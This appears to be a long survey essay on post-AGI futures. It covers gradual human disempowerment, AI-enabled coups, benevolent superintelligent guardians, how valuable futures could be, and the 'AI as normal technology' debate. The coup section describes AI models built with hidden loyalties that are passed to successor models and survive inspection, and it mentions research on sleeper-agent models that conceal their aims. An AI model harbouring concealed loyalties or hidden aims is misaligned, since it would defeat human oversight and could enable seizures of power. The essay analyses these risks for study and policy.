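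### How one loss feeds another

Normally one institution can correct another, as when a government regulates a market. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these corrections would often just move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Household budgets recover, but households now depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also regulates harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what people read. Giving voters more control over the state makes it more vulnerable to the influence AI-made culture has had on them.

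The same connections let companies turn economic power into political and cultural influence. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, and AI companies could use much larger profits to oppose limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect a loss of human control in one area to cause losses in the others, without any AI or person planning it.

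A process like this would take time, and people could interrupt it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. But mass unemployment would shrink the market for many companies' products, and it would enrage voters while people still filled the army and the civil service. The losses would probably become obvious before they became permanent. On the other hand, if growth kept most people comfortable, many might see nothing to resist.

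It is also hard to tell whether AI is empowering people or disempowering them. A politician who takes an AI's advice may represent voters better this year but only pass on the AI's decisions ten years later. Some of Duvenaud's colleagues are trying to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions on which forecasters could express their disagreements in numbers. Duvenaud once suggested including the rate of sexually transmitted disease, since a steep fall might mean that people had retreated into virtual worlds, but it might equally mean that there had been a medical breakthrough. The share of income going to humans could also mislead if human-machine hybrids won the legal right to be classed as human.

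Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenues, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect the limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because people have more reason to evade a rule the more profit it costs them, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind a country that doesn't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of control.

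### Whether ownership, advice or votes would protect people

The most natural objection is that if humans own every AI, the profits will go to them, and they will be richer than ever without having to work. Duvenaud responds by comparing these owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but they largely failed to share in a vast new source of wealth. By his account, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms in a much richer country. Similarly, kings once held nearly all the power but became figureheads as the real decisions moved to Parliament and the press.

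The analogy fits some owners better than others. The aristocrats lost ground because they owned fields and the new money came from factories. Somebody whose wealth is in a house and a pension may be in the same position, whereas somebody who owns shares in the leading AI companies owns the equivalent of the factories. Duvenaud pointed out in 2025 that small investors had no direct way to buy into Anthropic or xAI, because both were privately held. Even shareholders would depend on courts, registries and police to enforce their claims, and machines might be running all three. Still, the aristocrats who became slightly poorer were far from destitute, so the precedent gives good reason to expect owners to lose influence but little reason to expect them to starve.

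Most people own very little, so for them the reply depends on redistribution. A tiny fraction of a vastly larger economy could give everyone on Earth a good income. But paying that income would be enormously expensive at today's level of output, and by the time it became affordable, the people who needed it might have lost the leverage to insist on it. This is an argument for settling the terms early, while governments still need workers and voters.

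Another reply is that people will have superb advisers. An AI that served its user could warn her that a proposed law would weaken her rights, and help her organise against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he worries that people may all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as Europe failed to avoid the First World War. He also worries that governments may not let citizens have such advisers. No government wants an AI to help people build bombs, and few would be happy for one to organise a highly effective protest against itself. Officials might get AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets a restricted version.

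For this reason Duvenaud is attracted to open-source AI, which people can run on their own machines under their own instructions. But he is very worried about biological weapons, and he expects them to give governments a good reason to impose controls that then go too far. He thinks the written principles that developers train their models to follow will become a political battleground, and that countries should treat them as seriously as their constitutions.

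People may also hope that laws and elections will keep working, or even improve. Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*, an account of a July 2026 workshop in Seoul on using AI to strengthen democracy, describes a Japanese party, Team Mirai, that uses citizens' conversations with an AI chatbot to shape legislation. Tools like this could let voters express their views more precisely than a ballot every few years does. Duvenaud doubts that votes will have much effect on the most important questions. He predicts that every politician will promise to protect jobs or keep humans in charge, but none will have a workable way to slow automation while rival countries press ahead. His prediction depends on competition between countries, which an international agreement could change. A more basic problem is that election results only take effect if the people who control the weapons accept them.

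### Seizing power without followers

A ruler who wants to overturn an election today needs thousands of people to cooperate. Soldiers may refuse to fire, officials may leak the plan and workers may strike. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that such resistance is one of the main protections against tyranny and that AI could remove it. If machines did the work of these soldiers, officials and workers, a would-be dictator could seize power without their cooperation, as long as the machines obeyed.

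The simplest version needs no deception. Suppose a country buys combat robots during an international crisis. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him, and the manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and his orders without specifying which takes priority. He later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. He would not need to control the whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

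AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, most likely an executive at the company that built it. This would be hard to arrange now, because many engineers would have to help or ignore it. Once AI systems do most of the research, the executive could order one generation of models to build a hidden loyalty into the next. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually a version that had passed every inspection could be running the army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that conceal their aims until a chosen moment, although this deception is still crude.

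The last danger is a large gap in ability between a few people and everyone else. Forethought expects rising costs to leave fewer leading AI projects, and automation to leave fewer people inside them who can use the best models. It estimates that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as capable as a human expert. A handful of people with sole access to those copies could design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign with more brainpower than all their opponents combined.

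Such a coup might also be much harder to reverse. Duvenaud notes that when somebody claims on the radio to be the new president, people can now call soldiers they know to check whether it's true. They couldn't do that if the army were automated. A general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even do without his own supporters, whom dictators have always had to reward for their loyalty.

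However, human soldiers have often obeyed terrible orders, and a robot trained to refuse illegal ones might do so more reliably. Forethought wants developers to build in this kind of refusal. But armies today expect their machines to follow instructions and leave questions of law to the human operator. Generals may not want a weapon that decides for itself whether an order is constitutional, particularly during a war. Training machines to obey the law also makes control of the law more valuable, since a leader who could rewrite it could make the orders they wanted to give legal.

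A coup is a more definite event than gradual disempowerment, and the safeguards against it are more specific. Forethought recommends that outside experts audit models for hidden loyalties, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be able to command enough of it to take over. It thinks such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them begins early. A powerful leader could remove some of them, but most leaders also have reason to fear a coup by somebody else, while slow economic change presents no similar shared threat.

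The two dangers can combine, and Duvenaud thinks they probably will. In the future he considers most likely, people gradually become less involved in running the state as machines take over the army and the administration, and then something sudden happens, such as a coup or an alignment failure. But the remedies sometimes conflict. A strong world authority could stop the competition that pushes people out of the economy, but it would also be the most valuable target for anyone plotting to seize power.

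### The benevolent guardian

Suppose instead that nobody seizes power, and a superintelligence looks after humanity with perfect goodwill. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023) takes up this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* and argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. He relies on Pettit's account of domination, which holds that a master dominates those under its power even if it treats them kindly, just as a dog with the run of the house is still under its owner's control.

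Sparrow argues that it would not be enough for the guardian to interfere only in people's interests, or only after asking what they wanted. He says a good government must also be unable to carry on if citizens reject its reasons, and their final safeguard is that they can overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence that was able to defeat every attempt to limit it. People's only protection would be its kindness, so they would have good reason to flatter it. Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. He thinks people would fail it in front of any such machine.

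He doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence incapable of wanting to act against people. He also points out that permanently fixing its motives would lock in any mistake in its idea of human interests.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests the argument by applying it to a perfectly good God. God could also interfere in human lives at will, and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God doesn't exist, a conclusion that many people would resist. Luck suggests that those who resist it should give up the idea that we ought to want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI that could never oppose human wishes would let this happen. One that could oppose them would dominate people, but it would stop the destruction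 and so produce a better future. Parents also dominate small children, and few of us think that the children would be better off otherwise.

Luck shows that domination can sometimes be worth its downsides, but not that those downsides are small. He also says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. The comparison with parents is limited too, because most parents prepare their children to manage without them. A guardian's power would be harder to justify if the people in its care never became independent.

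Sparrow's argument has less force against a superintelligence that people really could correct or switch off, because they would not be at its mercy. But only the few people with access to the switch would have that control, and everybody else would be at their mercy. Technical success with alignment would make the AI answerable to its controllers, but to pass Pettit's test, a society would also have to make the controllers answerable to the public.

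Some opponents of the guardian worry less about being dominated than about losing the chance to achieve things. If machines make every discovery and settle every hard question first, a person can still study physics, but only in the way we solve a crossword whose answers are printed on the next page. That would be a real loss to scientists and inventors. It would less clearly make most lives meaningless, because people already enjoy cooking, playing chess and raising children without being the best in the world at any of them. The loss would be more serious in public life, where people's choices would be closer to suggestions because the guardian could always overrule them.

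### The search for a stable arrangement

In July 2025 Duvenaud and his colleagues held a workshop called "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria: Are there any good ones?" An equilibrium here is an arrangement that lasts because nobody with the power to upset it has reason to. The guests came from universities, AI companies, governments and charities. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* reports his view that nobody had yet proposed an "especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected". He hoped the event would make people realise that there was basically no plan, but feared it would instead suggest that experts had the matter under control.

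The political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe arguing that competition can force states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a game-theoretic model in which a stable outcome that protects citizens' welfare can exist when only two states compete. This case may apply if the United States and China pull far ahead of everyone else. The model shows that competition does not inevitably strip citizens of protection, but it doesn't show that the world would settle into the outcome that protects them.

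Other speakers looked at relations between very unequal beings and at whether cooperative values can survive against values that favour only expansion. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads the AI research lab Transluce, suggested filling the internet with examples of AIs behaving well, so that future models would learn good conduct from their training data. Duvenaud didn't think this would solve the problem, but he was encouraged that Steinhardt had agreed to speak with no idea in mind and then come up with a concrete proposal.

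A second workshop followed in San Diego that December. Nobody there had a good answer either, although participants had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Some thought alignment would be easy and wanted to get on with the remaining problems, while others thought it would be hard and hoped that the lack of any good outcome to aim for would persuade people to halt AGI. The call for a third meeting, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, set for Berkeley in May 2026, still included the question of whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that give no competitive advantage. The programme included a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and another on how to pause AGI.

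A few short meetings failed to find a stable arrangement, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Duvenaud describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences and has asked historians, economists and sociologists to do better. Nobody in 1700 could have described the institutions of a modern democracy. But those institutions developed while rulers needed their subjects, and new ones may have to be in place before that stops being true.

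Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he put the chance of doom by 2100, from sudden and gradual causes together, at about 70 to 80%. By doom he meant the loss of almost everything he valued, which could happen without everyone dying. He said his estimate would fall to 5 or 10% if he counted a future of flourishing but alien competitors as a good one.

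## Great futures may be a narrow target

Duvenaud's two estimates are far apart because they use different definitions of a good future. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of Forethought, set a higher bar than he does. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), they argue that humanity could avoid extinction, stay in control, become extremely rich and give nearly everyone what they want, and still achieve only a small fraction of the value within its reach.

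### Measuring how good a future is

They score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The best feasible future is the one humanity would reach at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, which they also call a eutopia, scores at least 0.9, and a mostly-great future scores at least 0.5. They score any other future by asking what gamble would be exactly as good as having that future for certain. For example, a future scores 0.3 if it is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

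On this scale, saying that a pleasant future is not even mostly great means that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitively obvious. They add that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it wrong to take, because perhaps nobody is entitled to stake other people's lives. The scale also leaves out some moral views. Someone who thinks a civilisation of monks and a civilisation of explorers are good in ways that can't be compared cannot give either of them a score.

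### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the scale to a future they call common-sense utopia. In it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Animals and artificial minds hardly suffer.

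Such a future could be missing something that is hard for us to see, since people have often failed to see what was wrong with their own societies. For most of the time since farming began, people lived with slavery, brutal punishment or the subjugation of women, and often even the victims didn't think these were wrong. On many moral views, something as serious is happening today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, people who care equally about people in all countries point to children dying of preventable diseases, and anyone who counts animal suffering can point to tens of billions of farm animals.

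A common-sense utopia might fall far short of the best possible future. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. If every happy life adds as much value as the last, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Its citizens wouldn't notice the loss, because the missing value would be in lives that never existed. But filling the galaxies could also be a mistake. Some philosophers count a life as a gain only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold, and by that standard a vast population of barely pleasant lives would be worse than no population.

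Artificial minds raise a similar dilemma. If people own them as they now own software, their lives may be much worse than they could have been, even if they don't suffer. If they get the vote, they may copy themselves until they outnumber human voters and run everything. That would be a disaster if human aims have some special value.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Some say pleasant experience, some say getting what one wants, and others include knowledge and friendship whether or not anyone enjoys them. All of them would support curing malaria, so the disagreement makes little practical difference today. It would matter more to an advanced civilisation that could create beings that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. If only experience matters, a society of scholars and friends would waste most of its resources by not creating such beings. But a galaxy full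 of them would be nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable moral view, and they don't say which view is right.

### Multiplying instead of adding

They treat the value of a future as a product of several factors to show how one flaw can do so much damage. Suppose ten factors matter, such as freedom, variety and the treatment of artificial minds, and a society scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. The product of the ten scores is only about 0.11, even though their average is 0.8. The society would need about 0.93 on every factor to be mostly great, and about 0.99 to be near-best.

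A single very low score reduces a future's value even more. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. They average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1 and are multiplied together, a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034, and one in a thousand scores about 0.48 or more.

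Multiplying makes sense when goods depend on one another. Someone with good health, a loving family and plenty of money may still have a poor life if they are severely depressed. Likewise, a world of happy, free people might lose much of its value if they were all copies of one person. But many goods seem to add up instead. A town with a bad theatre still benefits from a good school. How far the future falls short therefore rests partly on a moral judgement about which goods depend on one another.

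The result also depends on treating the factors as independent. If half of all possible societies are wise and score 0.98 on each of the ten factors, while the other half are foolish and score 0.62, the average score is still 0.8. But multiplying the ten scores gives the wise societies 0.82 and the foolish ones less than 0.01, so the average future is worth about 0.41 instead of 0.11. The same effect made extinction more likely when the steps towards it were linked. A society careful enough to treat artificial minds well would probably also think harder about how to use the galaxies, so assuming independence probably makes the outlook seem too bleak.

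In another respect the model is too optimistic, because none of its factors can fall below zero, so no future can be worse than extinction. A civilisation that spread intense suffering across the galaxies would surely be worse. If one future in ten were as bad as the best feasible one is good, and the rest scored 0.11, the average would be roughly zero, so making survival more likely would gain nothing on average. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) accepts that preventing such futures might be the top priority, depending on whether anyone can do much about them and on a person's values. He currently suspects that improving good futures matters more, but says he is far from certain.

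### Survival compared with flourishing

MacAskill uses low estimates of the future's value to compare two ways of improving it, which he calls "surviving" and "flourishing." Surviving means avoiding any catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing is how good the future is if humanity avoids those catastrophes.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the average future in which it survives has 10% of the value of the best feasible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best (0.8 × 0.1). Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to just 12.5% of the best would add as much expected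 value as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

The general rule is to divide the odds of surviving by the odds of flourishing. Here that means dividing 4 (80 to 20) by one ninth (10 to 90), which gives 36. With 95% for survival and 5% for flourishing, the ratio is 361, and with 99% and 1% it is 9,801. But other estimates can make survival an equal or larger problem. Someone who gives survival a 10% chance, roughly as MIRI does, and accepts MacAskill's 10% for flourishing should consider the two problems equally large. If survival has a 50% chance and the average surviving future has 80% of the possible value, failing to survive is four times as large a problem as failing to flourish.

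These figures compare the sizes of two whole problems, and nobody can solve either outright. MacAskill thinks people neglect flourishing more, since nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. But he also thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve, and work on it can only help if earlier events haven't already determined how good the future will be. He therefore considers the two roughly equal priorities.

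The 10% is also very uncertain. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he also wrote with Moorhouse, new arguments moved his estimate close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5 and 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, a figure of 1% would make the loss from failing to flourish 396 times the loss from failing to survive, compared with 36 times at 10%.

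### Whether people would steer towards the target

Those new arguments concern whether people would aim for the best futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a great future need not be very unlikely even if few possible futures are great. They compare this to aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though hardly any ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly.

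One hope is that people will come to agree about what is good. They already largely agree on health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose, and people who have plenty of all three must still decide what to do with them. Differences in values that matter little at first could lead people to want very different futures as they pursue those values further.

The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are only limited evidence that moral views improve with time, because we judge those changes by the values they gave us and would probably approve of wherever history had led. Much of this progress also happened because the victims protested, went on strike and argued their case. Chickens can't do these things, and a company could design artificial servants that never complain.

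Mistakes of fact and logic may cause much of today's moral disagreement, and superintelligent advisers could correct them. But many people may only want help getting what they already want, just as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that advice would be enough, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do exist, they may be so strange that people refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If they don't, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with exactly the same ones. Two people might both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. With such a narrow target, even that disagreement could leave each of them without most of what they value.

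Great wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. Current philanthropy is weak evidence against this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. People may also develop selfish desires with no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

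Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between groups with different values. If most people want common-sense utopia and a small group wants to create as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the whole Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the welfare of artificial minds could also pay others to treat them well, which might be cheap if the owners had no strong preference.

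Trade works less well when two groups want to use all the same resources in incompatible ways. People who want to fill the universe with temples to different gods can't achieve much more by trading than by dividing it up. Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Somebody who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover handed over some galaxies. Carrying out the threat could cause enough suffering to outweigh a great deal of good elsewhere. A minority also needs something to bargain with, which it would probably lose if a few people seized power. Preventing AI-enabled coups would therefore also keep more moral views in the negotiations.

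### Futures that nobody chooses

Both agreement and trade assume that people will decide what happens. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, examines what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming, which fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering. Farming populations therefore grew larger and usually won fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced.

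Artificial minds could undergo a similar process much faster, since they could copy and modify themselves. Those that worked harder or wanted fewer distractions would win more business and make more copies of themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but everybody feels forced to adopt, or states could agree among themselves to ban them. Defence could also become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals, as the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands could before ships reached them. If there is a 70% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that states then fail to coordinate, and a 50% chance that defence then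 has no decisive advantage, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about 17% after allowing for a 20% risk that humanity dies out first.

The 21% is a minimum only if competition would certainly take over in the absence of all three safeguards. Assadi notes that modern countries keep many inefficient practices, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, and still survive. He suspects this freedom may be temporary, because rapid growth and changing technology currently give societies room to be inefficient. He also leaves open how bad an unchosen future would be. Farming made many early farmers' lives worse, but it eventually supported the cities and universities that produced modern medicine.

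The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about ending races that leave every participant worse off, such as an arms race that makes two countries poorer without making either safer. Everyone in such a race has a reason to agree to stop. In other contests, he thinks someone with good values could copy a ruthless rival's methods, gather as many resources and then spend them on something worthwhile.

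Copying fails against rivals that Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want only to grow. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy for happy lives would have to save some of it, and so might fall behind. Locusts would also have no interest in a truce, because it would slow their growth. The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating them, but this might take a frightening amount of central control. Whether such control is necessary depends partly on unknown facts about warfare in space. If a civilisation could defend a galaxy with few resources, it would not need to grow as fast as its rivals to keep what it had.

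At the San Diego workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge gave a more hopeful account of competition. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced all the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit its weaknesses, which preserves variety. Competition also produced human kindness. Affection and anger at cheats helped our ancestors survive because groups whose members helped each other beat people who fought alone. Millidge suggested that competing AIs might develop similar values for similar reasons.

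Millidge listed conditions for this to happen. The AIs would need roughly equal power, so that a group could restrain any one of them. They would have to interact repeatedly, remember how others had behaved, and benefit from working together. They would also need limited computing power, since an agent that could calculate exactly when to cheat would have no use for a rule against cheating. He acknowledged that AIs may not meet these conditions. Some might become far stronger than the rest, and others might merge instead of cooperating.

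Critics of the talk replied that agents can cooperate without caring about each other. A partner who is loyal only while it benefits will turn on its allies when circumstances change, while a friend may not. Companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would have nobody in it to benefit. People have also cooperated while treating other species terribly. Millidge conceded that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs might not include people. His examples show that Carlsmith's bleak outcome is not inevitable, but they give people little assurance about their own place in such a world.

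### How demanding the standard should be

Many people will feel that a future with a hundred billion happy, free people cannot be a near-failure, however many galaxies stay empty. One defense of this view is that value has a ceiling. Once there were enough good lives, more of them would add little, so humanity could approach the ceiling without using most of the universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who gives equal credence to three moral views. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the one view where value has no ceiling, and 0.8 on the two where it does. The average is about 0.53, so the utopia barely counts as mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. If the gap matters more when value has no ceiling, that view should carry more weight and the score falls. Philosophers have no agreed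 method for comparing the size of this gap across moral views.

They also argue that most views with a ceiling are still hard to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total that each extra life adds almost as much as the last. If it applies only to what humanity adds, much depends on how good and bad things are combined. Suppose we add up the good and the bad separately, and one star system of happy people takes us halfway to the ceiling while one of misery takes us equally far in the other direction. A civilisation with 10²² star systems, all wonderful except for one miserable one, could then get no more than halfway to the ceiling.

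Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as evidence that even a view with a ceiling sets a narrow target. It could equally be a reason to reject that way of adding up value, because few people would think that one bad star among ten thousand billion billion destroys half the value of a civilisation. The alternative is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, which makes the target much easier to reach. They object that a million galaxies of misery, balanced by enough happiness and one extra utopia, would then count as mostly great. Both methods have conclusions that are hard to accept, so the argument for a narrow target is weaker here than for views without a ceiling.

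MacAskill has since proposed a view with a ceiling himself, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which he calls a first draft. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* explains that, on this view, the first lives of a particular kind add a lot of value, and further similar lives add less and less. This gives a civilisation less reason to fill galaxies with copies of one excellent life. But the best futures may still be hard to reach, because they would require an enormous variety of good lives.

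All of these standards are far above survival, dignity and agency. Common-sense utopia would meet those three conditions if its people also governed themselves and nobody had the power to take their freedoms away. It would be a good future even if it scored 0.0001, because the possibility of something better would not make its people's happiness less real. A low chance of a near-best future therefore does not imply a low chance of a good one. Someone could consistently give a good future a 60% chance and a near-best one a 3% chance.

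A near-best future might not meet the three conditions for a good one. If pleasure is all that matters, the best feasible future could consist of blissful nonhuman beings who decide nothing. MacAskill does not want anyone to commit to such a vision now, because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures look like. He would rather aim for what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can find its own way to something better. Such a state would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful public reasoning about major decisions. People could hardly maintain it without a real say in their common affairs, so protecting their agency may also be one of the better ways to keep a great future possible.

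## The view that good outcomes are likely

Some optimists doubt that superintelligence is near, or that the idea makes sense, and expect society to absorb AI roughly as it absorbed electricity. Others expect superintelligence soon and think people can manage it. Rapid progress counts against the first view but not the second, because people who hold the second already expect it.

### Slow spread and correctable mistakes

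In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity, and they expect AI to change the economy on that scale over decades. They present this as the median outcome but give no probability.

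Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. They argue that each stage can only move so fast, and that a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the harm from failing to modernise it is obvious.

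This slowness is reassuring if AI helps or harms people when it is deployed rather than when it is trained. A hospital that wants to let AI prescribe drugs has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own doctors, and any of them can stop a bad idea or demand changes. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without aligning it and without a scientific breakthrough. For example, a company might let an AI prepare payments but require a person to approve any above $10,000. The limit is outside the AI, so the AI cannot remove it by improving itself.

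For dangers that get past such limits, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means spreading many defences across society. In May 2026, their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* contrasted this with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Those efforts partly worked because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, and say that rival states can match the most advanced systems within months. Aguirre and MIRI would answer that advanced chips are such a bottleneck.

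In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption may therefore protect an accountant's job without protecting the accountant's bank from hackers. Their argument about misuse depends instead on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do.

Critics also dispute how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to them, objects that this is true only by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the people using it. After Garry Kasparov lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone. According to the reply, the human partner has added nothing since about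 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case that rewards fast calculation. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies that life on the African savanna would not have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because human ability comes from tools and training and is not fixed by biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives a better counterexample, which is predicting the shapes of proteins. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy, but this was not a natural limit, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

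Slow adoption is also a weak reason to dismiss the fear of gradual disempowerment, because people could lose influence without AI spreading suddenly. This could happen over decades, even as institutions corrected small mistakes.

### How the case for slow progress fared in 2026

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. They have since changed their emphasis. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. He took that possibility seriously but wasn't very worried about it. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan,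 who wrote it, now expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change.

The year's evidence on capabilities favoured their critics. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. The best model at the time managed tasks of about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a new model had reached roughly 12 hours by early March, and she already considered her forecast much too conservative. In November, Mollick's (2026) *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" an AGI, using a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan had said he would significantly revise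 his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Mollick's description suggests that the models are at least close to meeting that condition.

Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions held up better on long, messy work. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Naam found that at Google, too, extrapolations from benchmarks overstated by a factor of 41 the length of task AI could complete reliably. The wider economy also looked normal as of May, with average growth and American unemployment below 5%.

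Even some forecasters who expect superintelligence soon had predicted a gap of this kind. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and forecasters from the other camp expected AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. They also agreed that AI would mostly behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. The two camps disagree about what happens after that.

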